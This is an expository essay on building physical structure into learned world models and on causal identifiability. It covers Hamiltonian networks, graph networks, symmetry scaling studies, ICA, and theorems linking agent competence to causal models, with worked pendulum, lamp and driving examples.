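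### Conservation of energy

Physicists describe many frictionless systems with a function H(q, p) of position q and momentum p, which is usually the total energy. Hamilton's equations then give the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

If H does not depend on time directly, the chain rule shows that it stays constant:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt) = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

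The Hamiltonian neural network, which Sam Greydanus and colleagues published in 2019, outputs a single number, H, instead of predicting the motion directly. Differentiating H gives the right-hand sides of Hamilton's equations, and training adjusts the network until these match the recorded rates of change. The resulting motion conserves whatever H the network learns.

For a pendulum with a 1-kilogram weight on a light 1-metre rod, q is the angle in radians and

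H = p²/2 + 9.8(1 − cos q).

Hamilton's equations give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −9.8 sin q. A pendulum weight released from rest at 60° has an energy of 4.9 joules, passes the bottom at 3.13 metres per second, and rises to 60° on the other side. A network that predicts each step without the Hamiltonian constraint may add or remove a little energy each time, and these errors accumulate over a rollout, whereas the Hamiltonian network keeps the swing the same size.

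Momentum is sometimes hard to measure. A Lagrangian network instead learns a function L of position and velocity v, which for the pendulum is v²/2 − 9.8(1 − cos q), and calculates the acceleration from

d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂q.

This too gives −9.8 sin q, and it also conserves energy if L does not depend on time directly.

The conservation guarantee applies to the learned energy, which can differ from the true one. If training covered only swings of up to 30°, the network might learn a potential energy of 4.9q² instead of 9.8(1 − cos q), because the two differ by at most 2.3% over that range. If a push then makes the weight pass the bottom at 7.1 metres per second, the real pendulum goes over the top, while the model's pendulum turns back at about 130°, even though each conserves its own energy exactly.

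A computer also has to advance the equations in finite steps, and a poorly chosen method breaks the guarantee. The simplest method, which multiplies the current rates of change by the step length Δt, increases the energy of small swings by a factor of 1 + 9.8(Δt)² at every step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by a factor of 2.7 in 10 seconds. Symplectic methods, which preserve the geometry of Hamilton's equations, keep the energy error within narrow bounds if the steps are small enough.

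A Hamiltonian network cannot model friction, because Hamilton's equations conserve energy whatever H the network learns. If friction adds −0.1p to a pendulum's dp/dt, then dH/dt = −0.1p². Small swings lose about 63% of their energy in 10 seconds, so a 10° swing shrinks to about 6°. The network still predicts 10°, and training it on more recordings with friction would not help.

Dissipative variants add a learned friction term:

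dp/dt = −∂H/∂q − D ∂H/∂p,  with D ≥ 0.

The same calculation as before gives dH/dt = −D(∂H/∂p)², which is never positive, so the model can lose energy but can't create it. This weaker guarantee holds for every input, but the network also has to learn the amount of friction. If it learns D from slow swings, D may be too small for fast ones, where air resistance is stronger.

Kreiman and colleagues tested a closely related constraint on molecules. When their transformer predicted forces directly, the energy drifted considerably during simulations. They then fine-tuned it to output an energy and calculated the forces as the negative gradient of that energy. After this change, the energy stayed nearly constant in 100-picosecond simulations of five molecules, although training became less stable.

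### Objects and pairwise interactions

A graph network can represent a scene as a set of objects and compute their interactions in pairs. In a simple version, the acceleration of object i is

a_i = (1/m_i) Σ F(x_i, x_j),

where x_i describes object i, m_i is its mass, and the sum runs over all other objects j. One small neural network computes F for every pair. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) points out that the parts of such a network correspond to classical mechanics, with F as a force and the sum as the rule that forces add up.

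Because all pairs share F, the network has the same number of parameters for 3 objects as for 10. Going from 3 to 10 objects raises the number of pairs from 3 to 45, but each pair may be of a familiar kind. Handling new combinations of familiar pairs is called combinatorial generalisation, and it would cover the case of a planet with a second star. This case depends on summing over the other objects, because if the network averaged over them instead, two equal stars side by side would pull no harder than one.

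The constraint does not help when a pair is unfamiliar, for example because two objects are closer together than any in training. It also fails when the force between two objects depends on a third. In water, for example, a molecule shifts the electrons of its neighbours, which changes how strongly they attract each other. Designers can let F depend on three or four objects at once, but this takes more computation.

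Constraints on how objects move also require someone to decide what counts as an object. Brehmer and colleagues made their models move each object rigidly by averaging the predicted motion over its surface. This improved early results substantially, but a model with this constraint can't represent a glass that shatters.

Large scenes take a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects. Many molecular models therefore ignore pairs separated by more than a cutoff distance, typically 6 to 12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). This is a locality constraint, as is Liu and colleagues' restriction of an orbit model to its last two positions. The cutoff lets a model trained on small molecules run on large ones, but the model misses any direct force that acts over longer distances.

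### How much of the law of gravity did the designers supply?

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used a graph network to recover Newton's law of gravitation from the recorded motions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their data gave the positions of 31 bodies every half hour for 30 years. The network computed a force for each of the 465 pairs and learned a mass for every body except the Sun, whose mass they set to 1. They built in Newton's second law of motion, that a body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by its mass, and his third, that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other.

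After training, the average squared relative error of the predicted accelerations was about 0.2%. Rollouts followed the true orbits for several months before drifting away. Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression to 500 outputs of the part of the model that computed forces. Newton's law of gravitation had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity among more than 100 million candidate formulas.

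They replaced the neural network with this formula and estimated the masses again, and the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The predicted orbits became as accurate as those from Newton's law with the true masses. Vafa and colleagues had applied the same kind of search to a transformer trained on simulated orbits and found five wrong formulas.

The built-in laws supplied more of the answer than it may seem. Suppose the data show that body j accelerates every other body by μ_j/r², whatever that other body is. The second law then makes the force on body i equal to m_i μ_j/r². By the third law, the force on body j must be equally strong, so

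m_i μ_j = m_j μ_i.

The ratio μ/m is therefore the same for every body. If we call it G, the force is G m_i m_j/r². The product of the masses follows from Newton's laws of motion once the data show that a body's acceleration follows the inverse-square pattern and does not depend on its own mass. The learned masses were least accurate for bodies such as Venus and the moon Hyperion because μ_j can only be measured from the motion of other bodies, and these two barely move anything else in the data.

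Lemos and colleagues also gave the network the logarithm of the distance and had it return the logarithm of the force's strength, which turns an inverse-square law into a straight line with a slope of −2. They randomly rotated the data during training, which encouraged rotational symmetry. For symbolic regression, they supplied the precomputed distance and allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

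The data mainly had to determine how force depends on distance, together with the masses and G. This is still a real result, because the observations were incomplete and the network was not given the exponent or the masses. Lemos and colleagues say it was possible only with these assumptions. They also note that the formula should apply at any scale, while the neural network is accurate only for inputs like those in training. The formula applies more widely because of the preference for short formulas, since the 30 years of data would fit equally well with a law that changes somewhere beyond Neptune.

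### Equations as penalties

Engineers often know an equation but can't easily build it into a network. A physics-informed loss instead penalises the network for violating the equation. For a network q(t) that predicts the angle of the pendulum at time t, the loss could be

(1/N) Σ (q(t_i) − q_i)² + λ (1/M) Σ (q″(t_k) + 9.8 sin q(t_k))².

The first sum measures the error on N recorded angles q_i. The second measures how far the network's predictions violate the pendulum equation at M chosen times t_k, and λ sets the weight of the second sum. The times t_k need no recorded angles, so the engineer can place them where there are no data, including after the last recording. If the equation still holds there, the penalty gives the network information that the recordings don't contain.

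Unlike the constraint in a Hamiltonian network, the penalty guarantees nothing at times other than t_k, and even at those times training only makes the violation small. Suppose the points are a tenth of a second apart, starting at t = 0, and the network satisfies the equation exactly. Adding the wobble 0.01 sin³(10πt) to its prediction leaves the penalty at zero, because the wobble and its second derivative vanish at all the points. But between the points, the wobble changes the acceleration by up to about 30 radians per second squared, roughly three times the largest acceleration that gravity gives this pendulum. If new random points were chosen at each training step, this wobble would increase the penalty. That would not help at times later than all the points, where the network's prediction depends on its activation functions.

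A soft constraint helps when the equation is only approximately true. With the right λ, a network can fit recordings of a pendulum with slight friction even though the equation omits friction, which a Hamiltonian network's built-in energy conservation would prevent. If the known equation is reliable but incomplete, an engineer can also solve it directly and train a network to model only what it leaves out, as some hybrid weather models do.

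In a direct comparison, building symmetry into a network worked better than encouraging it with a penalty during training. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, penalised an ordinary network for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The penalty did not change how quickly the error fell as they increased total computation, but each training step required six times as much computation. The error fell faster for networks with the symmetry built in. The study tested only one simple penalty, so others might do better.

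### The case for learning structure from data

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued against building human knowledge into AI systems. In chess, Go and speech recognition, methods that relied on search and learning had eventually overtaken systems based on experts' knowledge, because they made better use of growing computing power. If his argument holds for world models, a large enough network will learn symmetries by itself, and a hand-built constraint will eventually only hinder it.

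Supporters of learning symmetries from data often cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold 2 had components that were equivariant to rotations, while AlphaFold 3 dropped them and used data augmentation. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a similar trend among models of molecules and materials, because augmentation performs about as well in these settings, is simpler and takes less compute. But AlphaFold 3 also changed much else, including how it generates structures and which molecules it covers, so we cannot tell from its success what effect dropping the equivariant components had.

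Data augmentation also relies on human knowledge. Rotating the training examples supplies the assumption that rotations don't matter through the data instead of the architecture. The same is true of the transformer that Kreiman and colleagues trained, despite the phrase "without physical priors" in their title. Sutton's argument is about discovering structure, so a fairer test of it would leave out the rotated copies.

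Kreiman and colleagues compared their billion-parameter transformer with eSEN, an equivariant graph network with 6 million parameters. Both were trained on the same 4 million molecular structures with similar computing budgets.

| | Transformer | eSEN |
|---|---|---|
| Energy error (meV) | 118.0 | 129.8 |
| Force error (meV per ångström) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Time per prediction, 100 atoms (ms) | 17.2 | 26.3 |

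The transformer's error was 9% lower for energies and 41% higher for forces. Forces determine how the atoms move next, so the force error seems more important for a world model. Yet in simulations of ten molecules, the transformer reproduced the typical distances between atoms better than two versions of eSEN. The reference for this comparison was another learned model.

The transformer had also learned some structure that engineers usually build in. Its attention, which controls how much each atom influences another, fell off with distance r roughly as 1/r² in the early layers. This learned locality was least reliable beyond about 20 ångströms, where attention levelled off, probably because the training data contained few atoms that far apart.

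### Does symmetry still help with more data and computing power?

Brehmer and colleagues tested this on simulated scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fell and collided. They compared an ordinary transformer with one that was equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in position. With practically unlimited data, the lowest error for a budget of C arithmetic operations was about

1.03 / C^0.268 for the ordinary transformer, and 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

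The equivariant transformer had about half the error of the ordinary transformer at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. If the formulas held at larger budgets, the ordinary transformer would catch up at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested, but the exponents are too uncertain to support or rule out that prediction. The equivariant transformer could also take up to ten times as long to train for the same number of operations, because current hardware runs ordinary transformers more efficiently. Both models had rigidity built in, so the experiment compared different amounts of built-in structure and did not test a model with none.

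The equivariant model's lead over the ordinary transformer was much larger when data were scarce, but augmentation removed it after thousands of passes through the data. *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026) found a similar trend in a different field and estimated that closing the gap completely would take an extremely large number of passes.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. They trained four kinds of graph network on up to 34 million molecular structures. For each kind, the error fell in proportion to C^(−γ), where C is the computing budget and a larger γ means faster improvement.

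| Network | What it computes with | γ | Fall in error from 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric quantities | 0.403 | 60% |

The order was the same when they measured training time instead of operations. But these networks differ in more than their symmetry. GemNet-OC improved faster than EGNN although it uses only invariant quantities, probably because its messages involve four atoms. Comparing versions of the same network gives better evidence. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that eSEN improved faster when it used more detailed geometric quantities. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, describes an earlier experiment of this type with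 the network NequIP. Its error fell faster with more data when its layers carried directional information, even though the version without it already respected rotations.

These results do not directly contradict those of Kreiman and colleagues. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because training became unstable at larger sizes, so their unconstrained network was a different and possibly weaker design. Kreiman and colleagues trained a large transformer but compared it with eSEN at only one budget, so their results can't show which of the two improves faster as the budget grows.

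In image recognition, the trend is the opposite of that for molecules. In *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026), the lead of a network equivariant to quarter turns over an ordinary one shrank by 9.7 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images. On the fitted line, the lead is about 14 points at 10,000 images and zero at about 267,000. Pretraining on other images could also replace the benefit of equivariance. In *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026), loosening the symmetry during training improved recognition of three-dimensional shapes even with little data. With a quarter of the training set, the strict network was right 48.6% of the time and the best loosened one 55.1%.

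This may be partly because the laws governing isolated molecules are exactly symmetric, whereas photographs have a top and a bottom, so the constraint eventually discards useful information from them. But *Benefit of Structured Representations* found that the degree of symmetry in a dataset did not predict how much the equivariant network gained, so this cannot be the full explanation. The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) reports conflicting findings even among models of rotating objects. Some studies suggest that exact symmetry slows improvement at large scale, while others find that it speeds improvement and that augmentation is better with little data.

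Most of these comparisons measure average error on test cases similar to the training data. A network without exact equivariance can have the lower average error and still fail on orientations missing from the training set. Exact equivariance guarantees the same accuracy in a new orientation as in the original one, but it would not help any of these networks with atoms at distances not covered in training.

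Engineers can also add structure without specifying a physical law. For example, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* reserves some internal variables for physical information, but the network still has to learn how the scene changes. In a controlled test, reserving the variables raised the physics score by 3.7 points. Training ordinary video variables to match the real future raised it by 0.5 points, while training the reserved variables to match it raised the score by 9.9. The full method added 0.45% more parameters and made a 16-billion-parameter model perform about as well as a related 64-billion-parameter model, though the smaller model had also received extra training on physical scenes.

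## When do the data determine the mechanism behind them?

An engineer who builds a conservation law into a world model already knows part of the mechanism. A model without built-in laws has to infer the mechanism from recordings, and quite different mechanisms can produce the same recordings.

### Two lamps that usually agree

Suppose a camera films two lamps, X and Y, that can each be on or off. In model A, a fair coin determines X, and Y copies X with 10% error. In model B, a fair coin determines Y, and X copies Y with 10% error. Under either model, both lamps are on 45% of the time, both are off 45% of the time, only X is on 5% of the time, and only Y is on 5% of the time. A longer film doesn't help distinguish the models, because they predict the same frequencies.

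If someone switches X on by hand, Y comes on with probability 0.9 in A but 0.5 in B, where X has no effect on Y. A robot that needs light from Y can't tell from the film whether switching on X will help.

Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) distinguishes three levels of question. The lowest is association, P(y | x), the probability of y when we see x. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The next is intervention, P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets x from outside, as when a shop doubles the price of toothpaste. The highest is the counterfactual, which is about what would have happened in a particular past case if x had been different.

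Counterfactuals, unlike interventions, depend on how random events turned out in a particular case. Model A does not specify how Y's errors arise. In version A1, a fault inverts the signal 10% of the time, making Y the opposite of X. In version A2, Y copies X perfectly 80% of the time, is stuck on 10%, and is stuck off 10%.

| Question | A1 (inverted signal) | A2 (stuck lamp) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
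| How often is Y on when X is on? | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| How often is Y on if someone switches X on? | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| X was on and Y was off. Would Y have been on if X had been off? | Yes | No | No |

An experimenter could switch X on and off a million times without learning whether A1 or A2 is right, because in both, Y comes on 90% of the time when X is on and 10% of the time when X is off. However, a planner that compares future actions needs only the second level.

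The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, generalises the example. For almost all mechanisms, complete knowledge of the observed frequencies leaves some questions about interventions open, and complete knowledge of interventions leaves some counterfactuals open. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) found that the first claim holds for every mechanism. The second has exceptions, including mechanisms in which chance plays no part.

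The theorem is about what data can establish without causal assumptions. According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), we need only the joint probabilities of the variables to answer questions about association. For interventions, we also need a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, and for counterfactuals we need the equations that connect the variables, including their sources of randomness.

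The recordings used to train world models show the order of events, which can rule out some mechanisms. If X always changes a second before Y, then Y does not cause X, and model B is wrong. But a hidden coin flip might set X immediately and Y a second later, with Y set wrongly 10% of the time. X would then precede and predict Y, but switching X on would not affect Y.

An assumption about the noise sometimes reveals the direction of causation, even without timing. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews models in which an effect is a function of its cause plus independent noise. Let X be the roll of a die, and let Y be X plus a coin toss that adds 0 or 1. We can't write X as a function of Y plus independent noise, because X may be 3 or 4 when Y is 4 but must be 1 when Y is 1, so the noise would depend on Y. If we assume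 that the noise is independent of the cause, then X is the cause. This doesn't work for the lamps, or for linear relations between Gaussian (bell-curved) variables, which fit such a model equally well in both directions.

### Height, weight and other possible factors

In the lamp example, we at least know what the variables are. A model that learns from images must also find them. Independent component analysis (ICA) formulates this problem as

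x = f(s),

where x is the observation, s is a list of statistically independent hidden factors, and f is an unknown function that turns the factors into what the camera sees. The aim is to recover s from x alone.

If f is linear, this works as long as the factors are not Gaussian. If f can be any smooth, invertible function, it fails, for a reason that goes back to a construction the mathematician Georges Darmois published in 1952. For any two observed variables x₁ and x₂, define

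z = P(x₂ is below its observed value | x₁).

Suppose x₁ is a person's height and x₂ is their weight. Then z is the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. Percentiles are spread evenly within every height group, so z is independent of height, and height and z together reproduce the data exactly. But we could equally start from weight and compute a height percentile, or start from any mixture of the two. Each choice gives a different pair of independent factors, and we can't tell from the data which pair is the true one.

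A latent model of two moving balls could therefore reconstruct every training video without having a single latent number that represents the height of either ball. This is harmless as long as new videos resemble the training videos. But if someone lifts one ball, all the latent numbers may change at once, and the model may treat a simple event as an unfamiliar one. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that many generative networks make the problem worse by assuming Gaussian factors, which can't be uniquely recovered even when f is linear.

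### Additions that restore identifiability

The percentile construction treats each observation as an independent draw, but video frames are not independent, and their order adds constraints. If two balls move independently, the first ball's current position must be independent of the second ball's position at every earlier moment. Most wrong choices of factors violate at least one of these conditions. Hyvärinen and colleagues report proofs that the factors are identifiable if each depends strongly enough on its own past and is sufficiently non-Gaussian. Even then, the model may put the factors in any order and rescale each one separately, for example by representing a ball's height as its cube.

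Recordings from several environments can do the same job. Suppose one ball moves more than the other in the morning and less in the afternoon, and the researcher knows which frames come from which period. In period τ, the logarithm of the probability density of an image x is

log p_τ(x) = Σ [b_i(s_i) + λ_(τ,i) q_i(s_i)] + log |det J(x)|.

The sum runs over the factors. The functions b_i and q_i describe the shape of factor i's distribution, and λ_(τ,i) describes how variable that factor is in period τ. The last term accounts for how the unknown f stretches space. It is the same in every period, so subtracting period 0 removes it:

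log p_τ(x) − log p₀(x) = Σ (λ_(τ,i) − λ_(0,i)) q_i(s_i).

Each additional period gives another equation of this form. If there are more periods than factors, and the periods differ enough, the equations determine every q_i(s_i) up to a linear mixture, which linear ICA can undo. In the simplest models q_i(s_i) is the square of s_i, so we learn how far each ball is from the centre but not on which side. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) gives the general condition that some recorded variable, such as a time period or an experimental condition, must change the factors' distributions in sufficiently diverse ways. According to *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024), a few distributions may separate only groups of factors, while more can separate the individual factors.

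Knowing about an intervention helps more directly. If we know that someone biased the coin behind X, and Y then comes on more often, X must affect Y.

Without that knowledge, a learner can assume that changes are sparse, meaning that each one affects only a few mechanisms. Suppose model A is right and someone replaces the fair coin that sets X with one that turns X on 80% of the time. In model A, only one number changes, because Y still copies X with 10% error. In model B, three numbers change. The probability that Y is on rises from 50% to 74%, the probability that X is on when Y is on rises from 90% to 97%, and the probability that X is on when Y is off rises from 10% to 31%. A learner that assumes sparse change will therefore prefer A. Some researchers apply this idea by selecting the causal model that adapts fastest after a change. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*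 (2020) found that the correct model adapts faster by a large factor when the intervention is on the cause, as it is here.

### Two balls that were never both high

Another approach is to restrict f. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, studied decoders, the networks that turn latent numbers into an image, of the form

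f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂),

where z₁ describes one object and z₂ describes another. This restriction leads to a guarantee of combinatorial generalisation. Suppose a model has seen both balls low, and each ball high while the other was low. Additivity then determines the image it has never seen:

f(high, high) = f(high, low) + f(low, high) − f(low, low).

Lachapelle and colleagues proved that a model with an additive decoder learns a separate part for each object and correctly generates every combination of the objects' individual positions from training. In their experiment, the training images never showed both balls in the upper half. The additive decoder could generate such images, but a similar decoder that wasn't additive could not. The additive model's latent numbers also ranked the balls' true heights more accurately on the unseen combinations, scoring 89.5 against the other model's 73.7,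 where 100 is a perfect ranking.

The guarantee requires the real images to be additive too, which rules out one ball passing in front of another, because the hidden part contributes nothing to the image. The model must reconstruct the training images exactly, and each object's position must have a distinct effect on the image. The images must also depend on the positions in a nonlinear enough way, because with a linear f any mixture of the two heights would fit equally well. The training positions must form one connected region, since otherwise the latent numbers could switch roles between separate regions. An alternative, the compositional decoder, requires each pixel to depend on only one object at a time. Lachapelle and colleagues showed that smooth compositional decoders are a special case of additive ones.

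The decoder must be restricted even if the model separates the objects. A model could have one latent number for each ball and still generate nonsense when both numbers are high, because nothing would tie the decoder's output there to its output elsewhere. The theorem also covers only how images depend on positions, not what happens next. If only balls that are both large and fast topple a bottle, the effect of size depends on speed, so adding the separate effects of size and speed gives the wrong answer for large, fast balls.

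### Rejecting shortcuts by comparing environments

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data without being part of the mechanism. Suppose two laboratories film balls hitting a bottle. Heavier balls topple it more often, but weight can't be seen on film, and in both laboratories most of the heavy balls are painted red. Colour correctly predicts whether the bottle falls in 80% of throws in the first laboratory and 70% in the second. Size, which does affect the result, predicts it correctly in 65% of throws in both. A learner that minimises its average error will rely on colour and do badly in a third laboratory where the heavy balls are blue.

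Comparing the laboratories reveals the problem. The learner can look for features Φ(x) for which

P(outcome | Φ(x)) is the same in every environment.

Size passes this test, but colour does not. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called invariant risk minimisation. It searches for features on which the same predictor is optimal in every environment, because a relation that belongs to the mechanism should still hold under interventions on other variables.

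With only one environment, every feature passes the test of having the same association with the outcome in all environments. Adding a second laboratory helps little if both painted their balls the same way, because colour is then equally reliable in both. Differences between environments can also cancel when shortcuts are combined. If colour is more strongly associated with the outcome in the first laboratory, and a sticker is more strongly associated with it in the second by the same amount, the sum of the two features has the same association in both. In general, with d shortcuts and E environments, requiring a weighted sum to have equal associations imposes E − 1 conditions on d weights. Some nonzero combination always satisfies them if d is at least E. A video contains thousands of possible shortcuts, so a handful of environments can't exclude them all unless the learner makes further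 assumptions.

The method can also reject a true cause. If the second laboratory used a heavier bottle, the effect of size would differ between the laboratories, and size would fail the test along with colour.

### What an agent's competence reveals

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked whether an agent that copes with a large set of changed environments must have learned a causal model.

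Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes some variables and makes a decision that does not affect the environment, such as a forecast or a diagnosis. They assume that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Before deciding, the agent receives a description of an intervention, which may fix a variable, shift it, or apply one of several such changes at random. They proved that, for almost all tasks of this kind, the best decisions under all these interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the agent's reward. If the agent's expected reward is always within a small δ of the best possible, we can still recover the probabilities with an error roughly proportional to δ, though we may miss weak causal links.

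The lamps show how the proof works. An agent bets on whether Y is on, without seeing either lamp. The experimenter announces that Y will be forced off with probability q, and that otherwise someone will switch X on. If p is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), Y is on with probability (1 − q)p. The agent should bet on "on" while this is above one half, and so should change its bet at

q = 1 − 1/(2p).

The agent changes its bet when q reaches about 44% in model A, where p is 0.9, and as soon as q is above zero in model B, where p is 0.5. We can therefore work out p from the bets alone.

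The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that real agents don't receive a description of each intervention and have to notice it through their senses. One of the paper's authors replied there that coping with unannounced changes is strictly harder, so an agent that can do it must have learned at least as much. The post's more serious objection is that the theorem shows only that an outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, using variables the outsider chose, not that the agent contains or uses such a model.

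Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that face new goals in an unchanged environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities stay fixed. The agent observes the whole state and never chooses at random. A goal can require up to n steps in sequence, and for every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

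|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.01 when n is 5,001.

To obtain the estimate, the researcher gives the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot must press a faulty button 100 times, and its first move commits it to the door opening either at most k times or more than k times. If the robot switches its commitment when k reaches about 70, each press opens the door with a probability of about 0.7. Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing similar is possible for agents whose goals extend only one step ahead. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, they estimated the probabilities quite accurately even though the agents failed some goals completely.

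They conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents. Two later papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that choose at random and see only part of the state, and needs far fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only good average performance. It also shows that agents which see part of the state need a memory that distinguishes histories with different likely futures, but that the hidden transition probabilities cannot in general be recovered from their success. The two results are compatible because, as Nayebi notes, Cifuentes defines goals in terms of the full state. Nayebi recovers answers about interventions but not, in general, about counterfactuals, for the same reason that experiments can't separate A1 from A2.

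Planning for new goals also requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. If X and Y are both part of the current state, a planner that knows how each action changes the pair can reach any goal without knowing whether X affects Y within a single time step. It needs to know this only when someone changes the mechanism that determines X or Y.

"World model" has a weak sense in these theorems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous, and that even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, can count as containing a world model implicitly. More importantly for extrapolation, the theorems assume success in all the relevant cases and derive a model from it, but they do not show that any training data produce such success. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave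 unidentifiable, however much it would benefit from one. If a robot has practised only with throws between 1 and 4 metres per second, the theorems imply nothing about its model at 6 metres per second until someone has established that it succeeds there.

### Can passive video or text contain enough interventions?

Most large world models learn mainly from recordings of what people or other machines did. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places this learning at the level of association, and it places methods that try actions and observe the results at the level of intervention.

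Recorded actions can mislead because people have reasons for them. Suppose a hazard outside the camera's view lies ahead in 10% of driving situations. Drivers brake in 90% of the situations with a hazard and never otherwise. With a hazard, the chance of a collision is 5% if the driver brakes and 50% if not. Without a hazard, the chance is zero.

| | Collision rate when the driver brakes | Collision rate when the driver does not brake |
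|---|---|---|
| In the recordings | 5% | 0.5% |
| If someone imposes the action in every situation | 0.5% | 5% |

Suppose a model learns from driving recordings in which drivers brake for hazards that the camera doesn't show. A model that fits these recordings perfectly will predict that braking causes collisions, and more recordings of the same kind will only make this prediction more precise. If the camera did show the hazards, the model could compare braking with not braking in the same situation and predict the effect of braking correctly. Recorded actions can therefore replace interventions when the recordings also show whatever influenced both the action and its outcome.

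Much everyday video comes close to satisfying this condition. When a child pushes over a tower of blocks, the child's reasons for pushing have little effect on how the blocks fall. Video also contains the kind of changes that make hidden factors identifiable. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that changes in variance are prominent in natural video. But many of their results require the researcher to know when the conditions changed, and all those with an unrestricted f require the image to reveal every factor, which fails whenever one object hides another. Hyvärinen and colleagues also point out that large public datasets are meant to be generic, so they can't rely much on specific interventions.

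A different advantage of text is that it contains the results of experiments. The sentence "we switched X on 100 times, and Y came on 90 times" is information about an intervention, even if a language model learns it only by predicting words. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore does not rule out learning causal facts from text. Language models have done very well on tests of causal reasoning, but Richens and Everitt note that researchers dispute whether they reason causally. A model may also learn a law from text without recognising where it applies. In Vafa and colleagues' small trial, language models mostly failed to apply Newton's law to unlabelled forces.

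A few deliberate actions can be worth more than any amount of passive data. If someone switches X on ten times and Y comes on nine times, the evidence favours model A over model B by

(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 40 to 1,

while another million hours of film would leave the odds unchanged. Dreamer 4 is encouraging in this respect. It applied what it had learned about actions in one Minecraft world to two others that it knew only from passive video. But the same keys do much the same things in all three worlds, so the experiment did not test a world in which a familiar action has an unfamiliar effect.

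## Can a planner rely on a model outside its training data?

A planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes. It may consider actions quite unlike those in the recordings, and it chooses among them using the model's predictions. A model that is accurate on recorded data can therefore still mislead a planner. Planning far ahead also requires long rollouts, in which early errors affect all later predictions.

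### How errors grow in a rollout

Let s_t be the real state after t steps, ŝ_t the predicted state, and e_t the distance between them. Both sequences start from the same state and follow the same actions. Suppose the model f̂ is wrong by at most ε when it predicts one step from a real state. Suppose also that it has sensitivity L, meaning that two states a distance d apart lead to predictions at most Ld apart. Then

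e_(t+1) = ‖f̂(ŝ_t) − f(s_t)‖ ≤ ‖f̂(ŝ_t) − f̂(s_t)‖ + ‖f̂(s_t) − f(s_t)‖ ≤ L e_t + ε.

Each step multiplies the old error by at most L and adds at most ε. After T steps, the error is therefore at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or εT if L is exactly 1. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is about 11.6 for L = 1.1, 0.5 for L = 1 and 0.1 for L = 0.9. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proved a version of this bound for models that predict probabilities.

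The bound assumes that ε holds at every real state the actions lead to. Training keeps the error small only on average, and only within the support of the training data. If a plan requires throwing a ball faster than in any recording, ε is unknown. The bound is also a worst case, since errors can partly cancel. It limits the distance between predicted and real states, which may have little to do with whether the plan succeeds. A one-centimetre error can decide whether a robot arm fits through an opening, while a one-metre error in the predicted position of a distant cloud makes no difference.

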